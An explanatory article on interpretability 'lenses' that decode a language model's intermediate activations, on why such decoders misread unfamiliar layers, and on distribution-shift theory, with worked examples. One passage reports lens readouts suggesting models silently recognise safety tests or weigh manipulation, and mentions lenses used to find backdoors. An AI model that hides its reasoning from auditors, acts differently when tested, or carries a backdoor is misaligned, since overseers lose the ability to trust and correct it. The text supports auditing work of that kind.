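# Trusting lens readouts of intermediate activations that the decoder was not trained on

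## What a lens does and why its input is unfamiliar to the decoder

A lens turns the internal state of a language model into words. A language model computes in a series of layers, and each layer passes the next a long list of numbers that people can't read directly. A lens takes this list from an intermediate layer and returns a readout, usually a ranked list of words with their probabilities. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, use lenses to see how a prediction develops across layers and to look for reasoning steps that don't appear in the model's output.

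Most lenses decode intermediate activations with the model's own output layer. This takes little compute and often works surprisingly well. But the output layer was trained to decode the final layer's activations, and a lens gives it activations from earlier layers. The readout consists of ordinary words whether it describes those activations accurately or is an artefact of the mismatch.

### From tokens to a prediction

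A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An unusual word can take several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) and sends the vectors through its layers. The largest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model that the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) examined in *interpreting GPT*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers.

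A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it. The running total at one token position is the residual stream, and its value at one layer is an activation. Write $h_\ell$ for the activation after $\ell$ layers and $F_{\ell+1}$ for everything that the next layer adds:

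$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_{\ell+1}(h_\ell)$$

(The attention part also reads the residual streams at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out.) Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, apply the rule repeatedly, so that the final activation after all $L$ layers appears as any intermediate activation plus the sum of the later updates:

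$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})$$

Three operations turn $h_L$ into a prediction of the next token. Normalisation brings the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token, multiplies the result and gives every token a score. Softmax then converts the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For just three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top token's probability to 0.87 without changing the ranking. The gaps between the scores determine how confident the output looks. The model does all this at every position, so each token in a prompt has a prediction for the token after it.

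### What the logit lens leaves out

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, applies those last three operations early:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The model's real prediction has the same form, with $h_L$ in place of $h_\ell$. Since $h_L$ is $h_\ell$ plus the later updates, the logit lens is equivalent to setting the sum of those updates to zero. When applied after layer 12 of the 48-layer GPT-2, it leaves out the updates from the remaining 36 layers.

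Ordinary training does not prepare the unembedding to decode intermediate activations. During training, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights based on the prediction error. The unembedding receives only the final activation, $h_L$. The error also shapes the intermediate layers, but only through their effect on the final output, and no part of it rewards an intermediate activation for making sense when decoded with $W_U$. *LLM Microscope* (2025) attributes the resulting mismatch to this gap in training. GPT-2 is a slightly special case because it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end. That matrix is therefore trained on both the input and the output of the computation, but still not on the activations in between.

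Belrose and colleagues explain why decoding an unfinished activation with the logit lens can give a wrong answer rather than just a vaguer one. The lens replaces the later layers' updates with zero, which they call a somewhat arbitrary value. If those layers add, on average, a vector that is far from zero, then the unembedding was trained only with that vector present, and the network may depend on it as a fixed offset. Leaving it out shifts the scores. Because the average is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular one, so the shift has nothing to do with what the activation holds.

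In a thought experiment from nostalgebraist, a model performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way and the later weights compensate. The rotations preserve all the information and the final predictions are identical, but the logit lens would produce nonsense at every intermediate layer. The lens therefore needs the activation to hold information in the form the output layer can decode. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), singles out this assumption as the method's critical limitation. Real transformers don't rotate their activations arbitrarily from layer to layer, but how far their representations drift varies between models and has to be measured.

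### A decoder that cannot abstain

The output layer produces a ranked list of tokens for any vector, even one made of random numbers. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If every token fits a vector badly, the least bad one still ranks first and the probabilities still sum to one. Normalisation removes another possible warning that the input is unfamiliar, because it rescales vectors of abnormal length to the normal length.

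A high probability doesn't show that the readout is reliable either. It means that one token's score is much higher than the rest, and training did not penalize large gaps between scores for vectors that never reached the unembedding. The decoder can therefore assign a high probability to a token on unfamiliar input for reasons unrelated to what that input contains.

In the first few layers of GPT-2, nostalgebraist found readouts that were sometimes simple, sensible guesses about the next token and just as often "weird nonsense", such as the word "Garland". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorts the top readouts of the logit lens by how common each token is. In early layers, most of them fall outside the thousand most common tokens. The likeliest explanation it offers is that most of the vocabulary does too, so picking tokens at random would give roughly the same result. Some researchers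 therefore look only at layers where the output seems legible. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricts its readouts to the last ten layers.

Legibility is a weak test, though. "Garland" is a perfectly legible word.

### Spider or eight

Whether a readout is wrong depends on whether it should match the model's final prediction or the intermediate concepts the model uses to reach it. The two differ in an example from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and its top prediction was 8. To get there, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. Their Jacobian lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers.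 When they replaced the component of the activations that corresponds to "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

Midway through that computation, the model has identified the animal but has not yet counted its legs. Reading out "eight" from an activation at this point would be faithful to the output, because it matches the model's final prediction, while reading out "spider" would be faithful to the contents, because the activation already carries that information and later layers can use it. The swap to "ant" is the reason to believe that later layers did use it. No single top word can be faithful in both senses here.

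In the second sense, an activation carries only information that later layers can use, as they used "spider". An activation doesn't automatically carry "eight" just because someone could compute "eight" from it. The activations at a middle layer, taken over all positions, fully determine the model's answer, so a powerful enough decoder could work out "eight" from them. But then the decoder would be doing the counting, and its readout would be little evidence of how far the model had got.

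Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, makes the same distinction between a best guess at what the model will represent in its final layer and the current raw contents of the residual stream. He expects to find "spider" in the residual stream because a multi-step computation has intermediate results, and these have to pass through the residual stream, which is the bottleneck between layers. But they may not be in a form that any lens can read. Lincroft and colleagues warn users of their teaching tool that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list.

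Faithfulness to the output is much the easier of the two to grade, because the model itself supplies the right answer. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution $q$ (here the readout) lies from a reference distribution $p$ (here the model's final prediction):

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree exactly and grows as $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. It is measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. If the vocabulary contains only "spider" and "eight", and the model's final output gives "eight" a probability of 0.9, then a middle-layer readout that gives "spider" 0.9 has a divergence of about 2.5 bits. This is a poor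 score, even though the readout correctly names what the model was working with.

No comparable formula measures how faithfully a lens readout reflects an activation's contents, because there is no reference list of those contents to check it against. Researchers instead use prompts where the intermediate step is known in advance, or edits like the exchange of "spider" for "ant".

### Readouts of things that are not there

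A hallucinated readout names, often with high probability, content that the activation does not carry. "Garland" would be a hallucination if the activation carried nothing about garlands. "Eight" would also be one at a layer where the model had not yet computed the number, even if it correctly forecast the answer, because it would misdescribe the activation at that layer.

The problem is easiest to see in decoders that write whole sentences. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards that names the date and the host, Carl Reiner. Given an activation from that text, a decoder might report only that an award ceremony took place, which is true but incomplete. Or it might hallucinate, naming the wrong host in a fluent and specific sentence. The paper's list of likely causes includes a poor fit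 between the activation and the decoder, and the decoder's own tendencies as a language model. A decoder trained on English prose will name a plausible host for an award ceremony whether or not the activation specifies one.

Such errors can appear alongside real information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four publicly released decoders of this sort. Another model, shown only the decoders' explanations, answered classification questions about the original texts with 79 to 86 percent accuracy. But a judge model that checked the explanations claim by claim found more than three quarters of the claims contradicted or unsupported by the texts. The judge compared the claims with the text, not the activation, so it would mark a decoder wrong for correctly reporting an unsupported guess by the model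 that read the text. I would be surprised if such guesses accounted for most of the failures, and an invented surname is hard to explain this way.

That allowance probably covers few of them. For example, one decoder, given a sentence about the singer Jonn Hart's real name, produced three different made-up names for him.

### Four responses, and who depends on them

Researchers have responded to the mismatch in four main ways:

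- The logit lens leaves the output layer unmodified and relies on intermediate activations being close enough to the final format.
- The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues puts a learned affine translator (a matrix plus a constant vector) in front of the output layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction.
- The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues also uses a matrix, but computes it from the model's derivatives, that is, from how small changes to an intermediate activation alter late-layer activations on average.
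- Trained decoders drop the borrowed output layer and fit a language model to intermediate activations directly, so that it can describe them or answer questions about them.

The choice matters most to people who use lenses to look for reasoning that a model does not write out. Gurnee and colleagues report readouts such as "leverage" and "manipulation" during safety tests, at points where the model's text contained nothing so explicit, and "fake" and "fictional" where the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tries to quantify such readouts. It adds up the probability that the Jacobian lens gives to chosen groups of tokens and checks how well the totals predict the behaviour of a model built for the purpose. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses lenses to search for backdoors, which are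 behaviours that stay hidden until a trigger appears in the input.

Work like this looks for what the model's output omits, so the output cannot confirm the readout, and a lens's faithfulness to the output is little help. A hallucinated "fake" could persuade an auditor that a model had recognized a test as fake when it had not. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to produce many false positives and to miss things as well, and recommends it mainly as a source of hypotheses for auditors to check by other means. The lack of a meaningful readout is just as hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues find that readouts from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise. They do not know whether those layers hold nothing of the kind they are looking for or whether their lens cannot read it.

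## What distribution-shift theory predicts

A spam filter trained on one group's email may do badly for a new user who gets a different mix. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, and they have worked out conditions under which a model's accuracy carries over to unfamiliar data. A lens raises the same problem within a single model because it applies a decoder trained on final-layer activations (the source distribution) to intermediate-layer activations (the target distribution).

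Distribution-shift theory distinguishes several kinds of error, which look different in the readout and need different corrections. No theorem in this area can guarantee that an individual readout is correct.

### Inputs change, and so do the right answers

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, gave formal definitions to a field that had been using the same names for different things. Write $P(x)$ for the distribution of inputs and $P(y\mid x)$ for the probability that $y$ is the right answer to input $x$, with $S$ for source and $T$ for target:

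$$\text{covariate shift:}\quad P_S(x)\neq P_T(x),\quad P_S(y\mid x)=P_T(y\mid x)$$

$$\text{concept shift:}\quad P_S(x)=P_T(x),\quad P_S(y\mid x)\neq P_T(y\mid x)$$

When a spam filter is applied to a new user, covariate shift means that the user gets different email but agrees with everyone else on what counts as spam. Concept shift means that the same message has a different correct label, for example because the new user wants newsletters that everyone else throws away. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both change at once, which they considered rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve".

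Moving a decoder to another layer changes its inputs. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariances of activations differ more as more layers separate them. The correct outputs change too, because a direction that represents one thing at layer 10 may represent something else at layer 40.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) provides evidence for this second change by comparing a concept's direction where a model starts to assemble it with its direction where assembly ends. Across 493 concept-model pairings, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. In about 15 percent of pairings, the directions were nearly perpendicular. A decoder that reads the late direction would mostly miss the early one. Some of the difference may come from the model adding new material alongside the old direction rather than rotating it.

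*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) found a simpler kind of rotation in 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2. A single rotation, fitted to ordinary tokens and never to the concepts, carried the whole arrangement of concepts from one layer to the next and explained 93 percent of the variation. Two models trained from different random starting points had matching output directions, but their concepts lay in frames about 90 degrees apart. Training seems to fix the coordinates of the final layer and leave those of the middle layers largely free. This is a mild, real-world version of the earlier thought experiment in which every layer rotates its input.

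It is hard to define concept shift as "the same vector" meaning different things at two depths, because a vector of 1,600 numbers will practically never occur twice. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that $P_S(y\mid x)$ can take any value where the source distribution never puts an input, so the difference between source and target answers is undefined there and no sample can estimate it. They instead match source inputs to target inputs so that the total distance between partners is small, then compare the right answers within each match. For lenses, concept shift then means that nearby vectors at two depths have different correct readouts.

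### A bound that needs a right answer

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard guarantee for classifiers that answer yes or no. A readout contains many such answers, for example whether "spider" scores higher than "ant". Let $h$ be the decoder, $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rates on source and target, and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of classifiers under consideration, here all linear ones. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the bound is

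$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

The source error is zero if we define the correct answer at the final layer as whatever the model predicts, because the output layer produces that prediction.

The divergence $d$ compares final-layer activations, $D_S$, with intermediate ones, $D_T$. Any two linear classifiers disagree at some rate on each set, and $d$ is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all possible pairs of classifiers. Researchers can estimate it without labels, roughly by training a classifier to tell the layers apart. If a linear classifier can do that perfectly, $d/2$ reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound permits any error rate, so it doesn't show whether the decoder will fail.

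Even this term takes a lot of data to estimate. With GPT-2's 1,600-number vectors, the theorem's sampling allowance is still about 0.3 after ten million independent activations from each layer.

The last term in the bound comes from the proof's use of the best joint predictor $h^*$, the classifier with the lowest combined error on the two layers.

1. On the target, the decoder's error is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the decoder and $h^*$ disagree.
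2. Going from target to source changes that rate of disagreement by at most half the divergence, by definition.
3. On the source, the decoder and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time.

Adding these terms gives the bound, where $\lambda$ is the sum of $h^*$'s errors on the two layers. If $\lambda$ is large, no single decoder in the class is accurate on both layers, and success at the final layer is no guide to accuracy at the intermediate one.

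Estimating $\lambda$ requires correct labels for the intermediate layer. The activations alone don't determine these labels, because they depend on what the readout should be faithful to. Midway through the spider prompt, "spider" should score higher than "eight" if the readout is meant to reflect the activations' contents, but not if it is meant to reflect the model's output. These different labels give different values of $\lambda$ for the same activations. For faithfulness to the output, the model's outputs serve as labels, and training one decoder on both layers gives an upper estimate of $\lambda$. Researchers have labels for the contents only where they already know the intermediate steps.

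Some contents are hard to label even then. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, averaged a model's activations over texts about a mathematical concept, such as a ring, and subtracted the average over other concepts. The result was nearly perpendicular to the direction that most raises the score of the concept's name, with cosines from −0.06 to 0.11 in a 7-billion-parameter model. The activation reliably differs when the text is about rings, but this difference barely raises the score of the word "ring". Whether "ring" would be a correct readout depends on how correctness is defined, and the bound has no numerical value until someone chooses a definition.

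The $\lambda$ term matters even when the two input distributions match exactly. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. The source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, with label 0 in the lower half and 1 in the upper half. The target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, with label 1 in the lower half and 0 in the upper half. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, is right on both sets. Now add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. The two input distributions become identical, both spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the labels conflict at every point, so any classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on the whole target. A translator fitted only to give intermediate activations the statistics of final-layer ones could make a readout wrong in the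 same way.

Assuming that there is no concept shift does not help either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which source and target points alternate along a line, with every source point labelled 0 and every target point labelled 1. No point has two labels, so this is pure covariate shift, and the divergence can be made as small as one likes because the points alternate. A classifier fitted to the source is still wrong on nearly every target point. The paper proves that without labelled target examples, no algorithm can guarantee success by assuming covariate shift plus either a small divergence or a small $\lambda$.

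Lenses escape this result if the aim is only to forecast the output, because the model then supplies the target labels.

### What the omitted updates contain

The bound limits how bad things can get without describing the errors. For that, it helps to look at what the logit lens leaves out, which is the sum of all later updates, $u=h_L-h_\ell$. Ordinary least squares splits it into three parts:

$$u=\bar u+M(h_\ell-\mu_\ell)+r,\qquad M=\operatorname{Cov}(u,h_\ell)\,\operatorname{Cov}(h_\ell)^{-1}$$

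Here $\bar u$ is the average update, $\mu_\ell$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$, and the matrix $M$ captures the linear relationship between the updates and the activation. The remainder $r$ averages to zero and is uncorrelated with every coordinate of $h_\ell$. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this projection to analyse the Jacobian lens, whose average derivative equals the least-squares slope when activations are normally distributed. The split itself needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

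Leaving normalisation aside for now, the model's final scores are

$$W_U h_L = W_U h_\ell + W_U\bar u + W_U M(h_\ell-\mu_\ell) + W_U r$$

and the logit lens keeps only the first term on the right.

**The constant** causes token bias, the fixed shift in scores described earlier. If the later layers raise one token's score by an average of 3 relative to another's, the lens understates its relative odds by a factor of about 20, whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by averaging readouts over many texts and comparing them with the model's average output. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. The constant may not account for all of the difference in GPT-Neo, because a changed basis can also distort the averages. Adding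 a fixed vector to the activation before decoding corrects the part that the constant causes.

**The linear part** causes wrong tokens in the readout. When later layers rotate or stretch what the activation holds, the direction that will eventually raise token $i$'s score is $(I+M)^\top w_i$, but the logit lens uses $w_i$, the token's row of $W_U$. Anything the activation stores along another token's row is then read out as that token, consistently across inputs. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the top readout in more than half the layers was often the input token. One plausible explanation is that the residual stream starts as the input token's vector and later layers subtract it. If they subtract it in proportion to its size, that subtraction belongs to the linear part.

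A single learned linear map can help correct for this shift. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) decodes the vectors that individual components write to the residual stream. In the middle layers, accuracy was about 5 to 8 percent with the raw unembedding and 30 to 36 percent with the map. On the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", the map made the machinery that produces "worst" visible six layers earlier than the raw unembedding did.

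**The remainder** causes loss that no affine map can repair. Part of the remainder depends nonlinearly on the activation. Suppose an activation stores two yes-or-no facts as +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the final answer depends on whether the facts match. Neither fact alone helps predict the answer, so the best slope is zero and the best affine readout gives both answers equal probability, even though the activation determines the answer. A more flexible decoder could find the answer, but only by doing the computation that the later layers do.

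The rest of the missing information comes from other token positions. If attention hasn't yet copied a name from earlier in the text, the activation doesn't contain that name, so a decoder that sees only this activation can't recover it.

The size of the remainder varies with depth. Yan and colleagues measured the nonlinear error in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that it shrank as the layer they were reading approached the final one. Oskin's results on small models suggest that the last few layers contribute a lot to the remainder. Over those layers, the best-fitting rotation captured only 38 percent of the change, and 64 percent of the resulting state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state could supply. These percentages don't measure the remainder exactly, because an affine map can also stretch and so might predict some of the content that a rotation misses.

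### Three tokens in two dimensions

An example small enough to check by hand shows a confident error and its repair. Suppose a model has three tokens, two-number activations and no normalisation. The unembedding rows are

$$A=(1,0),\qquad B=(0,1),\qquad C=(-1,0)$$

At the final layer, the model stores token A as $(4,0)$, along A's own row. At an early layer, everything is rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise from its final position, so the model stores A as $(0,4)$.

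The logit lens multiplies $(0,4)$ by each row and gets scores of 0 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. Softmax turns these into

$$p_B=\frac{e^4}{e^0+e^4+e^0}\approx 0.965$$

and about 0.018 each for A and C. The activation holds A perfectly clearly, and the readout is B at 96.5 percent.

The vector $(0,4)$ already contains the information needed to identify A, and a translator that turns vectors a quarter-turn clockwise sends it to $(4,0)$. The scores become 4, 0 and −4, and A gets a probability of about 0.98.

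The early layer stores B as $(-4,0)$, which the logit lens reads as C with probability 0.98. It stores C as $(0,-4)$, for which the lens gives A and C probabilities of about 0.495 each. Counting the error on A, the same fixed rotation produces two confident errors and one undecided readout. A user who trusted only confident readouts would accept both errors.

The example also shows concept shift, because the vector $(0,4)$ occurs at both depths but means A at one and B at the other. If the three tokens are equally common, Chen and Xia's matching by distance pairs early A with final B, early B with final C, and early C with final A, so the correct answers differ within every pair.

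### How confident a bad readout looks

Without normalisation, length alone can create confidence. In the example, $(0,1)$ gives B a probability of 0.58, $(0,4)$ gives 0.965 and $(0,8)$ gives 0.9993.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a general version for networks whose output is piecewise linear, as it is when every unit passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. Under a very mild condition on the weights, scaling almost any input $x$ up to $\alpha x$ makes the probability of some class tend to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The network therefore becomes almost certain of its prediction when the input is scaled far enough from the training data.

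Normalisation blocks this route. Scaling an activation by any positive $\alpha$ leaves its normalised version unchanged (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

$$\operatorname{norm}(\alpha h)=\operatorname{norm}(h)$$

The theorem assumes inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply even to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It therefore doesn't prove that the logit lens must be overconfident at early layers.

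Differences in direction remain, though, and two of Hein and colleagues' observations apply to them. First, nothing in linear scores lowers confidence when a direction is unfamiliar. Hein and colleagues contrast this with networks that score an input by its distance from training examples, which give all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from the data. Second, dividing all scores by a constant "temperature", a common fix for overconfidence, can't pick out the unfamiliar cases because it uses only the scores.

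Once an activation is normalised, the readout's confidence depends on the size of the unembedding rows. If 50,257 rows and an activation of 1,600 numbers all point in random directions, and the activation is normalised to a length of 40, the top token gets less than 0.1 percent of the probability when the rows have length 1, and typically around half when they have length 8. Real rows and activations are far from random, so this example shows only that a meaningless readout can be either flat or confident even when the activation's length is limited. Belrose and colleagues also describe a few dimensions with very high variance, spread unevenly across layers. If one of them accounts for most of an activation's length, normalisation shrinks everything else and can flatten the readout.

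In experiments, ordinary classifiers often become less confident, rather than overconfident, on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less familiar, predictions moved towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that is the frequency of each class in the training data. This happened because unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, until the network's built-in constants dominated the output. Adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network, were an exception.

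The logit lens has little of this protection. Normalisation rescales a weak signal to full length, and many language models have no constant in the unembedding to supply default scores. If an activation is nearly perpendicular to every row of the unembedding, the scores are all similar and the probabilities spread evenly over the vocabulary instead of returning to the frequencies of real text, so "Garland" may get as much probability as "the".

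### Calibrated and blind

A translator with a constant can output those frequencies by default, and its training rewards it for doing so. In a variant of the three-token example, the early activation is $(0,4)$ on every input and so carries no information. The model's final answer is A in 70 percent of cases, B in 20 percent and C in 10 percent, each time with near certainty.

The translator has to give the same readout every time. The readout with the lowest average KL divergence from the final answers is the average of those answers, which has probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An affine translator can produce it with a zero matrix and the constant vector $(0.973,-0.280)$, which gives scores of 0.973, −0.280 and −0.973.

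This readout is perfectly calibrated against the final answers, since A is right in 70 percent of the cases where the readout gives it 70 percent. But the readout doesn't depend on the activation, and replacing the activation with random numbers would leave it unchanged. Giving the translator activations that vary at random from input to input wouldn't change the result either, because the best matrix would still be zero.

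The blind translator scores well on the usual measure, average divergence from the final answers, even though it doesn't use the activations. On these inputs, the logit lens always gives B a probability of 0.965, and its average divergence is about 4.7 bits. The translator lowers that to about 1.2 bits by adding a constant. The tuned lens has a constant like this at every layer, so a large drop in divergence at an early layer could come from the constant alone.

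In the table, the translator is the best affine one for matching the final prediction.

| Condition at the intermediate layer | Predicted logit-lens readout | Predicted translator readout |
|---|---|---|
| Later updates are small and the coordinates match the final layer's | Close to the final prediction | Much the same |
| The average later update is far from zero | The same tokens too high or too low on every input | Bias removed by the constant |
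| The information is present in turned or stretched coordinates | Wrong tokens, consistent across inputs and sometimes confident | The right tokens |
| The answer depends on the activation only in a nonlinear way | Tokens with no reliable link to the answer | Close to the average rates, although the activation determines the answer |
| The answer depends on text that attention has not yet brought in | Whatever the activation's direction happens to favour | Average rates, sharpened only by what the activation does hold |
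| The activation carries nothing about the answer | Flat or confident, with no bearing on the answer | The average rates: calibrated and blind |
| The activation holds an intermediate step in output coordinates, such as "spider" | "Spider" | Closer to "eight", as far as an affine map can predict it |

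## The case for reading with the unmodified output layer

A translator trained to match the model's final predictions can score well without using the activation. The logit lens has no parameters to fit, so it can't learn how common each answer is or how to finish a computation that the model has only started. If "spider" gets a high probability at a middle layer on prompts about spiders, but not on similar prompts about ants, the activations must already differ along the directions that the model uses to output "spider" rather than other words.

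The readout also measures a real contribution to the model's output. Later layers add to the residual stream, so an activation's component along the "spider" row of the unembedding stays in the total and raises the final score for "spider", unless a later layer cancels it. Normalisation rescales this contribution. A learned translator may instead respond to a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer.

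Cancellation is the weak point. In the three-token example, later layers rotated A's early activation away from B's row. Barez and colleagues add that the method is correlational. It shows at most what someone could recover from an activation, and doesn't test how the model uses it. The case for the unmodified output layer therefore depends on whether real models keep their intermediate results in output coordinates.

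### Early results on BERT and GPT-2

A few months before nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, Kao, Wu and colleagues tried much the same thing on BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020). BERT's output layer could reconstruct the input sentence from any layer's activations, although it had been trained only on the final layer's. This held for a wide variety of BERT-based models, even with some layers duplicated. But this is a fairly easy test, because the residual stream starts out as a vector for the input word, and layers that change it little leave that word readable.

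In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist used the unmodified output layer to read activations from the largest GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", intermediate layers favoured "million" as the next token. The model's final prediction was a comma, though the text continues with "billion". After "an aut", one intermediate guess was "oreceptor", before later layers reached the correct "oregressive". By the middle layers, the token that would finally come first usually ranked high already. A mismatch between the activations and the output layer is unlikely to produce this pattern by itself, because few of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would be sensible continuations at any given point.

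In another example from the same post, the text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low at that position until the last few layers. At the first "plasma", the input word kept an unusually high rank through the later layers. The lens can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The model may have stored the word at the first position and copied it to the second only at the end, in which case the low rank was accurate. Or the second position may have held the word earlier in a form that the output layer couldn't decode.

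### Why layers might share coordinates

*interpreting GPT* suggests two features of transformers that could explain why the lens works on GPT-2. First, each layer adds to a running total, so a layer can easily learn to leave that total unchanged. Second, weight decay, a common training penalty on the squares of the weights, favours gradual change. If the size of an update is proportional to the weights behind it, one update of size 10 incurs a penalty of 100, while ten updates of size 1 incur a total penalty of 10.

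A change of coordinates requires a larger update. To turn a vector by 90 degrees, a layer has to subtract all of the old vector and add the new one, which takes an update about 1.4 times as long as the vector. A model could still learn to do this, although nothing in training rewards it for its own sake.

These arguments explain why a direction might keep its meaning from one layer to the next, but not why an early layer would use output coordinates in the first place. If layer 10 writes an intermediate result for layer 20 to use, that result can lie along any direction layer 20 can read. Only the final answer has to align with the unembedding. The logit lens should therefore work best on early versions of the final answer and worse on intermediate steps such as "spider", where the Jacobian lens is the main alternative.

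### Failures on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In May 2021, nostalgebraist extended the tests to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, an open family similar to GPT-2 in design. The lens largely failed on GPT-Neo. Researchers commenting on the forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* report that it produced extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last, though it worked somewhat better on the larger versions.

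One of the researchers found a probable contributor in the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, whose token vectors share a large constant part. The vectors have an average length of 11.4, and their mean has length 11, so the part that distinguishes one token from another is only about 3 long, or roughly 7 percent of the squared length. When the researcher decoded GPT-2's input vectors directly, the top readout was nearly always the input token. With GPT-Neo, it was always the token with the longest vector, whatever the input. This is an extreme form of the constant error described earlier, and it would also affect the middle layers if the constant part persists there.

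As a remedy, nostalgebraist kept the model's last layer as part of the decoder. Belrose and colleagues write the extension as follows, here with the softmax included:

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell+F_L(h_\ell))\big)$$

$F_L$ is what the last layer adds. If a model converts its results into output coordinates only at the end, this decoder includes the conversion and still has no parameters to fit. But the last layer normally receives activations from the layer before it, so the unfamiliar input now goes to the last layer instead of the unembedding. The last layer also does its own computation, including bringing in information from other positions. A correct readout therefore no longer shows that the answer was already in output coordinates, only that one more layer could put it there.

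The extension helped only partly. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the 32 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. (The token bias described earlier is a separate problem, and can remain where readouts look sensible.)

On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often returned the input token instead of a prediction of the next one, in more than half the layers. This is a poor prediction of the next word, but it may describe the activation correctly. GPT-2's early layers almost never looked like the input. The same lens can therefore show mostly the input token in one model family and mostly the model's next token in another, and nothing in the readout identifies which it is showing.

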